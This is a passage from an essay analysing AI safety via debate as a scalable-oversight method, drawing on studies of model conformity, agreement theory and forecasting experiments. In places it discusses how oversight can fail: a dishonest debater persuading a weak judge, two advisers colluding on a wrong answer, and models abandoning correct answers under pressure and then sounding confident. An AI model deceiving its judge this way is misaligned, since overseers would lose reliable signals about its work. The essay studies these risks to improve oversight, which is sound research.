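Conformity explains only part of the rise in unanimity. Asking the judges to look again, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of the rise. Showing them the real verdicts with no reasons brought it to 91.5%. The arguments seem to have added very little. The sample contained too many easy cases, because judges more often failed to give a readable verdict on the contested ones. Shu recommends running any outside check before the judges look again or see each other's answers, while their disagreement can still show where the mistakes are.

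Unlike the forecasters, Shu's judges agreed on nearly everything after only one exchange. The comparison is uneven, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly about a question nobody could check. Still, people often agree too little to learn from each other, while models may agree so readily that an observer learns almost nothing from their agreement.

### When the right answer gives way

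In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started out right, along with most of the others, finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Those facing a wrong majority did worse, and how much worse depended on the model. In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava found that discussion among small models acting as judges lowered their accuracy in every arrangement tested.

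Some of these models would have changed their answers anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models changed 37% of their answers to one set of exam questions just by reconsidering them. In a further test, models kept their answer after reconsidering it but switched to another model's answer after seeing it in 29% of cases. Some of these switches were improvements.

Models that give in to pressure seem to become confident in their new answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) looked at cases where models abandoned a correct answer under pressure. The models had initially assigned a probability of about 6% to the answer they were pushed towards, and the pressure raised that by 79 percentage points. A judge would see a confident model and no sign that it had earlier favoured the correct answer.

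This is surprising given that Prasad and Nguyen's debaters grew more confident the longer someone argued against them. The models and tasks differ, but so do the instructions. A model told to win a debate holds its position, while one invited to reconsider often abandons it. A model's stubbornness may therefore depend largely on the role the researcher assigns, whereas a person's is usually part of their character.

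### Cooperation instead of combat

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published at a conference in July 2026, tries to make use of models' willingness to change their minds. Its method resembles the search for cruxes in the 2023 project on AI risk:

1. Two models answer a question separately. The researchers keep only questions where they disagree and one of them is right.
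2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux of the disagreement.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker model reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary debate, in which neither side could switch, on very difficult exam questions. These are the average scores for two pairs of advisers, each with two different judges:

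| Source of the final answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after the cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

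Cooperation beat debate by 13 points. Debate was a weak baseline, though, because one of the two answers was always right and a judge could have scored 50% by guessing. If the judge had known which adviser was better, trusting that adviser would have worked better than either method.

A further test used questions that each adviser got right about half the time, to remove the advantage of having one stronger adviser. Cooperation then averaged about 59% correct and debate about 42%. So the cooperative discussions did move towards the right answer, mostly with the second pair of models.

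They did so rather haphazardly. The paper counts how often each model kept or changed its answer, from which one can work out how often it gave way when it was right and when it was wrong:

| Model | How often it gave way when its answer was right | How often it gave way when its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 48% |

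GPT-4o nearly always adopted the other answer, whether or not its own was right. Kimi was the best at telling whether its own answer was right, but it still gave up more than a quarter of its right answers. By contrast, scientists in adversarial collaborations tend not to concede even when they should.

The judge contributed very little. The two advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. That suits a weak judge who would only be confused by a debate. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with cooperation, probably because they could make some use of the disagreement. Cooperation also depends on the advisers honestly trying to find the right answer. If both had had a reason to agree on the same wrong answer, this judge would almost certainly have accepted it.

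## What does human non-convergence predict for model debate on questions with little evidence?

Models that talk a question over tend to end up agreeing whether or not they are right, so their agreement is weak evidence for the answer. Lasting disagreement between people looks more informative. If 22 well-informed people can argue about AI risk for eight weeks and barely move, a judge who listens to two models argue about the same thing may not learn much either. Spelled out, the pessimistic reasoning goes like this:

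1. Capable, well-informed people have argued about evidence-poor questions for months without agreeing.
2. If the arguments were good enough to show an able listener which answer is right, the people who were wrong would have changed their minds.
3. So the arguments are not good enough.
4. Two models would have much the same arguments and evidence to work with.
5. So hearing two models debate such a question won't make a judge much more likely to be right.

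The forecasters fit step 1, but steps 2 and 4 are doubtful. People can resist a good argument for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a model may find arguments that people missed. Step 5 is also about a judge, who may not have a side to defend. For example, both judges in the Rootclaim debate decided for Miller, while Wilf did not change his mind.

### Agreeing to disagree

Step 2 treats holding out against a good argument as unusual, which it would be among ideally rational people. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two such people can't "agree to disagree". If they started with the same prior beliefs about everything, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* points out that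 this holds even if neither has any idea what evidence the other has.

Two people can reach agreement without giving each other any reasons. Suppose somebody draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and the question is whether it is either 3 or 4. Alice learns whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Both know all the possible groups, but not which one the other was told. The number is 1.

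- Alice knows the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says "one in three".
- Bob knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says "one in two".
- Alice says "one in three" again.
- Bob now reasons that if the number were 4, Alice would have started with 4, 5 and 6, and his own answer would have ruled out 5 and 6. She would be certain by now. She isn't, so the number isn't 4, and Bob says "one in three" too.

They have agreed on the best estimate anyone could make from what they know. The answer to the question is still no.

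People can also agree too early. If Alice sees one coin toss, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the two match, both will immediately say 50% and have nothing left to discuss, although between them they know the answer. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) distinguishes this kind of agreement from the belief two people would reach by sharing everything they know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

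In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they meet Aumann's conditions, she should expect Bob to move to 90%. He might move to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but 90% is her best guess. Real conversations don't go this way. The forecasters had weeks to consider each other's forecasts, and the median sceptic's forecast hardly changed.

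Aaronson first suspected that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. After all, two people who told each other everything they knew would agree, but nobody has the time. This turned out to be wrong. For two people with the same prior to get within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

1/(δε²)

messages of two bits each, however much each of them knows. To get within ten percentage points 90% of the time, that is about 1,000 messages, or 2,000 bits, which is roughly the information in 250 typed characters. (The formula leaves out a constant factor, and other methods sometimes need fewer bits.)

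The calculations behind such a conversation are harder than the exchange of messages. Aaronson also showed that people with limited computing power can imitate the conversation well enough that an outside referee couldn't tell the difference, and that the effort doesn't depend on how much they know. But the effort grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that term equals a billion for the same ten points (ε = 0.1) and 90% (δ = 0.1). Aaronson concedes that this isn't practical. The guarantee also averages over the shared prior, and he leaves open whether people still agree quickly when the world doesn't match that prior.

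The lack of perfect common knowledge also doesn't explain much of people's failure to converge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that there is still a limit to how far apart two people's estimates can be when they have only approximate common knowledge of them.

Aaronson concludes that people fail to converge because they don't share a prior. He writes that what five-year-olds are taught at Sunday school partly sets their priors, rather than serving only as evidence for updating a common prior over all possible religions. An awkward objection is that if your prior depends on your teachers or your genes, you have little reason to prefer it to someone else's. Aaronson answers that you can work out what you would believe with another person's prior and still not believe it.

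Lasting disagreement shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed, but most of those conditions concern the people, so it doesn't show that the evidence is weak. Two copies of one model come much closer to meeting the conditions, since they start with the same priors. Even different models are not very far apart on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading models for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least 10% of humanity. The answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a factor of about five in odds. The medians of the two human groups in 2023 differed by a factor of about 200, though Rosenberg and colleagues had picked those groups for their differences and asked about a worse outcome over a longer period. The models may give similar answers because they learned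 from much the same text, in which case they could easily be making the same mistake.

### What better debaters could fix

Aaronson lists more than a dozen possible reasons for disagreement, from dishonesty to the cost of computation. For model debate, five causes matter most:

| Why people might not converge | Could better debaters remove it? |
|---|---|
| Motive: they want to win, or have a reputation or money at stake | Largely. Researchers assign the sides and somebody else decides, but the judge may have motives too |
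| Limited time and skill | Mostly, until the judge runs out of time to read |
| Intuitions they can't put into words | Sometimes |
| Different priors | No, though they can show the judge where each prior comes from |
| No evidence that discriminates between the answers | No, unless they find some that everyone else overlooked |

Motive is the easiest problem to deal with. A model debater behaves as if it wants to win, but the judge knows this and also hears from an opponent with an equal and opposite interest.

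Lack of time probably mattered in the 2023 project, where nobody got to forecasting how several cruxes together would change their views. Two models could work through the combinations in an afternoon. They could also try thousands of candidate cruxes, and might find a better one than people did.

Intuitions are harder to assess. An experienced researcher may sense which analogy fits without being able to say why, and that sense may have some value. A good debater can sometimes find the reason behind it. But an intuition is useful evidence only if the person has had some way to learn which of their intuitions are right, and nobody has had practice predicting human extinction. A debater who argued fluently for such an intuition might make it more convincing than it deserves to be.

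Better debating doesn't remove the last two causes. A judge also has a prior, and if no observable evidence favours one answer, the judge will end the debate with either that prior or whatever belief the more persuasive debater convinced them to adopt.

These causes make disagreement a poor guide to how good the arguments are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disputants fail to agree in 95% of cases where the evidence is too weak to settle the question, and in 70% of cases where a neutral judge could have worked out who was right. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the evidence was too weak should raise that to 58% after learning that the disputants failed to agree. The 70% is a guess, but it isn't absurd, since Kahneman and Treisman still disagreed after seeing the results of their own experiments.

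The fact that people didn't converge predicts little about model debate unless we know why they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups could list each other's main arguments and that no short-term question divided them much. The main causes of their disagreement were therefore most likely different priors and a lack of evidence that could decide between their views, neither of which debaters can fix. This makes the pessimistic conclusion about model debate on AI risk by 2100 fairly plausible, though it rests more on these findings than on the failure to converge.

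### What a debate can do to two judges

Suppose one judge starts at the sceptics' final median of 0.12% and another at the concerned group's 20%. Each should multiply their odds (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") by the debate's likelihood ratio, as Rootclaim does with its evidence. A probability of 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012 and 20% is odds of 0.25, so the debate needs a likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.0012, or about 208, to move the sceptical judge to 20%. Few arguments about the future are that strong. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each would be enough, since 3⁵ is 243, but arguments about AI risk are rarely independent because they tend to rest on the same few assumptions.

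Now suppose both judges hear the same debate, agree about what it is worth and update correctly:

| What the debate is worth | Judge who starts at 20% | Judge who starts at 0.12% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 3 to 1 for catastrophe | 43% | 0.36% | 42.5 |
| 208 to 1 for catastrophe | 98% | 20% | 78 |
| 3 to 1 against | 7.7% | 0.04% | 7.7 |
| 100 to 1 against | 0.25% | 0.001% | 0.25 |

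A debate that provides 3-to-1 evidence is a good debate, because both judges learn from it and move in the same direction by the right amount. But the gap between them more than doubles, so someone who measures success by convergence would call the debate a failure. If it had gone the other way, the gap would have shrunk to 7.7 points, and they would have called it a success.

The two judges' odds differ by a factor of 208 in every row. Shared evidence never changes that factor if both judges read it the same way. Their probabilities come close together only when the evidence has pushed both near 0% or both near 100%.

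Among the forecasters, the sceptics' median odds rose to 1.2 times their starting value over the eight weeks, and the concerned group's fell to 0.75 times theirs. People who had learned the same thing and interpreted it the same way would have moved in the same direction. These small moves towards each other look more like each side treating the other's opinion as weak evidence, although one or two people changing their minds can also shift a median, and some of the concerned group were reacting to the news.

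### The ceiling

Judge accuracy has an upper limit that no protocol can raise. Take a question with even odds at the start, and suppose that everything anyone could find out about it, put together, has a likelihood ratio of *L* in favour of one answer. A judge who makes perfect use of all this will be right with probability

*L*/(1 + *L*)

The judge will be right 95% of the time if *L* is 19, but only 60% of the time if *L* is 1.5. In the second case, even an entirely fair judge hearing brilliant debaters will be wrong four times out of ten, because the evidence points to the wrong answer that often.

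There is even less to learn than the 60% figure suggests. Completely settling an even-odds question provides one bit of information, while evidence with a ratio of 1.5 provides, on average, 1 − *H*(0.6), or about 0.03 bits. Here *H* is the measure of uncertainty that Rosenberg and colleagues used for cruxes, taken in base 2.

A debate like this should end with the judge saying "60%, and I can't do better". That answer would be useful to a supervisor, who could then act cautiously or wait, but it is less useful for training. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch depends on a reward signal that developers can mostly trust, so that they only have to check that the model isn't getting much less reward than it could. Verdicts that are wrong 40% of the time don't provide that signal. A debate between "yes" and "no" may also be the wrong format here, since neither debater gets to defend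 the honest answer. Debaters could instead argue that the judge's current probability is too low or too high.

### Arguments that add no evidence

The ceiling applies to a judge who has already drawn every conclusion the evidence allows, which no real judge has done. An ordinary judge may need to be told that 91 is 7 × 13, even though a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it.

The same thing can happen to a lesser degree on questions that no calculation will settle. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and reads two reports, each of which seems to favour "yes" by 1.5 to 1. The judge multiplies the two ratios, gets 2.25, and says 69%. A debater then points out that both reports rely on the same interview, and the judge correctly lowers the estimate to 60%, though no new evidence has come in. Debaters can also catch a judge who gives probabilities that contradict each other, such as a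 higher chance of catastrophe by 2050 than by 2100.

The main reason not to dismiss model debate on evidence-poor questions is that the judge may not make full use of the evidence available. Debate can at most raise the judge's accuracy to what an ideal reasoner would achieve with the same evidence. If that limit is 60% and the judge reaches 52% alone, debate can add up to eight percentage points. The possible gain could be considerable when a weak judge faces a lot of complicated evidence. It was probably smaller for the forecasters, many of whom were among the best in the world at weighing evidence and had already spent weeks on it.

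Debate can also make an imperfect judge's conclusions worse. The judge with the two reports had to understand that a shared source makes the second report redundant. A dishonest debater could have insisted that the reports were independent, and if the judge couldn't check, the more confident debater might well have won. Whether debate gets the judge closer to the ceiling depends on whether good corrections are easier to recognise than bad ones, and people who argue about debate tend to disagree about that.

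### Is a lie easier to refute than to tell?

*The limits of AI safety via debate*, a 2022 forum post, shows an argument about this making progress. The post originally listed objections, which Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disputed in the comments. The updated version keeps the original claims and adds a note under each one on what had changed.

In the running example, a time traveller has to convince somebody in 1800 that he played the online video game *Fortnite* that morning, while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. The judge has never heard of electricity or the internet. The post argued that some ideas take too long to break down into parts such a judge can check, and that the traveller has to establish several claims while the opponent only has to refute one. Shah answered that the judge doesn't need to understand electricity, and only has to find the claim about it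 more plausible than the denial. The opponent also has to choose which part to attack and can't switch later, so the debate follows a single path however large the whole argument is.

The author gave up most of the objections but defended one for longer, about a case where our physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to teach the judge a new theory, while the liar can argue within the familiar one and will sound better if the judge stops listening early. Shah replied that the honest debater can keep pointing out where the old theory fails and introduce the new one gradually. They eventually agreed that whether debate works depends on whether, in the post's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

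Shah's point about poking holes works well for physics, where a wrong theory makes wrong predictions that somebody can check. It helps much less when the true answer has as many holes as the false one. A debater can fault any analogy between AI and earlier technologies, and can equally fault any analogy between AI and the arrival of a cleverer species. If both cases look full of holes, the judge again has to decide which seems more plausible, and that depends on the judge's prior. The post also raised the case of a nature-versus-nurture debate that might need studies lasting several generations. Even if the judge only has to compare plausibilities, the evidence from those studies would still be missing.

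The author changed his mind largely because he had misunderstood how the procedure works and Shah could show him where, so reasoning could resolve their disagreement.

Other critics compare debate with public discourse, where a simple falsehood often beats a truth that takes a textbook to explain. A longer explanation gives an opponent more to attack. If the true case has 20 steps and each seems 98% likely to the judge, the whole case seems 67% likely and will lose to a one-step falsehood that seems 75% likely. The same critics also compare debate with a perfectly efficient market, which will supply too many lollipops if people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Skilled debaters will likewise supply whatever convinces the judge, so the verdict will reflect any systematic difference between what is convincing and what is true.

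One reply is that people in public arguments often want status or belonging, and a judge who cares about the answer has less reason to want these. Shah replied to a similar objection that a flawed simple argument doesn't stay simple for long when an opponent can say what it leaves out. People may also be able to reject any proposal that is too complicated to judge and ask the models for a simpler one. That should help when they are choosing between plans, but it won't help with a forecast of the next 75 years, because the events being forecast can't be replaced with simpler ones.

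In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a forum user's write-up of the recording. Yudkowsky joked at the start that they would resolve all their disagreements within the hour. They took turns stating beliefs that they thought the other would reject, and each held his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky went first, saying that current human institutions, or anything much like them, cannot align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss Irving's new organisation and then scalable oversight in depth.

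That organisation is Resolution, which Irving co-founded and which works on aligning superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours. Irving is not an optimist by ordinary standards, since he thinks that combining several safety methods could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He expects a sharp change as models pass human ability, because people can usually tell whether a model's work is good until then, but afterwards models will increasingly decide the feedback that trains their successors. How hard it is to align superhuman AI is itself a question with little evidence, because nobody has yet built such a system and checked. Ninety minutes were unlikely to settle it, so a failure to do so would add very little support to the pessimistic reasoning about debate.

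### Rival predictions

The pessimist and the optimist expect different results from an experiment because the pessimist thinks a lack of evidence limits the judge, while the optimist thinks the problem is poor use of the evidence.

| What to measure | If evidence is the limit | If the judge's reasoning is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Debate against a neutral summary of the same evidence | No difference | Debate is better |
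| More capable debaters, same evidence | No further gain | Further gain |
| The judge's confidence | Should stay modest; if it rises, accuracy won't | Rises along with accuracy |
| Questions asked long before the answer is known | The gain disappears | Some gain remains |

There is a less welcome possibility, that more capable debaters make the judge *worse*. The first two rows would show that as well.

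The essential comparison is between debate and a neutral summary. Most experiments have compared debate with consultancy or with a judge working alone. On a forecasting question, neither comparison would separate the value of the debate from the value of the facts in it. Every judge should get the same facts, and the debaters should have no others.

### Debating questions that resolve later

Forecasting questions suit this test because they have no answer at the time of the debate but get one later. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 settled markets on Polymarket, a prediction market, and asks models for a probability without letting them look anything up. An experimenter could hold debates on questions like these and compare the judge's probability before and after each debate.

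Judges should be scored with the Brier score, where lower is better, because accuracy alone would miss the most common failure, overconfidence. Suppose that on a set of even-odds questions, the evidence favors one answer by 1.5 to 1. A judge who gives that answer 60% each time is right 60% of the time and scores 0.24 on average. A judge whom the debaters have persuaded to say 90% is also right 60% of the time, but scores 0.33. The second judge would have scored 0.25 by ignoring the debate and always saying 50%. Experimenters should also check calibration, by seeing whether the answers a judge calls 60% likely are right 60% of the time.

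Even a perfect debate would improve the score by only 0.01 on these questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, an experiment would need about 750 independent questions, several times as many as most debate experiments have used. Irving has complained that experiments on scalable oversight have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. The score to beat may also be lower than 0.25. If only 30% of the questions resolve "yes", somebody who always says 30% scores 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares models with the base rate as well as with each other.

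Three details of the design matter:

- The answer must not be in any model's training data. Using questions that are still open is the safest way to ensure this.
- The question must not give the answer away. In the tests for *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, the model learns when a market was originally due to close, but not when it actually did, because a market that closes early has often done so for a reason.
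- The same question should come up at several dates. *AIA Forecaster* uses five, spread between a market's opening and its resolution. Evidence usually builds up as the date approaches, so an experimenter could watch what happens to the value of a debate as the evidence gets thinner.

We can now estimate the ceiling too. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. If a weak judge scores 0.22 alone and a top forecaster scores 0.16 with the same facts, there is room for debate to improve the judge's score by at least 0.06 points. If both score 0.22, better reasoning would probably help little.

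*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) comes close to testing this. It examines whether models can identify cruxes, the questions on which forecasters' disagreements depend. One prompt has a model make the strongest case it can for a high probability, then attack each of its arguments and argue for a low one. Another has it imagine the range of forecasts a group of superforecasters would give and look for the cruxes behind them. A single model plays both sides, so this isn't a debate before a judge. But a model that could find better cruxes than people did in 2023 would remove one of the obstacles that better debaters are supposed to remove.

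### Playing the future more than once

A real event happens only once, so its outcome can't show whether a 60% forecast was right. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers can replay a saved game from the same point as often as they like. If a war breaks out in 600 of 1,000 replays, its probability at that point was about 60%.

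This would be very useful for studying debate. Two models could argue about whether the war will happen, in front of a judge who sees the same saved game, and the experimenter could compare the judge's final probability directly with 60%. A handful of positions would replace hundreds of news questions. The experimenter could also pick positions where the outcome is close to even and check whether the judge ends up near 50% or convinced of one side. Unlike the future of AI, though, a game has fixed rules that the models may know well.

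Answers that arrive later could also train better debaters. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes rewarding a debater for information gain instead of persuasion. The reward would be

*I*(*Y*; *m* | *X*, *M*)

which is how much the debater's message *m* reduces uncertainty about the right answer *Y*, given the task *X* and all the earlier messages *M*. A debater who moved the judge from 50% to 90% on weak evidence would gain from it under the usual reward and lose by it, on average, under this one. The proposal is untested, and it needs to know the right answers during training, which is what debate was meant to do without. Forecasting questions would provide them after a delay. The same paper observes that models are often very confident about claims they can't verify, so there is something to correct.

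### From next month to 2100

Success on questions that resolve in a few months wouldn't show that debate works on questions about 2100. Short-term questions usually have similar past events to learn from, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on them had little to do with people's views of long-term risk. Lessons a judge learns from debates on short-term questions might likewise be of little help on long-term ones.

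Conditional questions are a step closer, because disputes about AI risk are full of them (if a model can copy itself, how much more likely is a catastrophe?). Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The people he spoke to thought that models had improved since, but were still behind the best human forecasters. The Institute's dashboard relies on such forecasts. When each of the four models assumed that AI would be more capable in six months than it expected, the median increase in their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was a factor of 1.42, though nobody will know for years whether that was about right.

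Questions about AI progress would be the best place to start. They resolve quickly, they bear on the longer dispute, and forecasters do badly on them, so a debate has room to help. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. An experimenter who had staged a debate on that question in July, with a judge who started at 5%, would already know whether the debate had moved the judge toward the correct answer.
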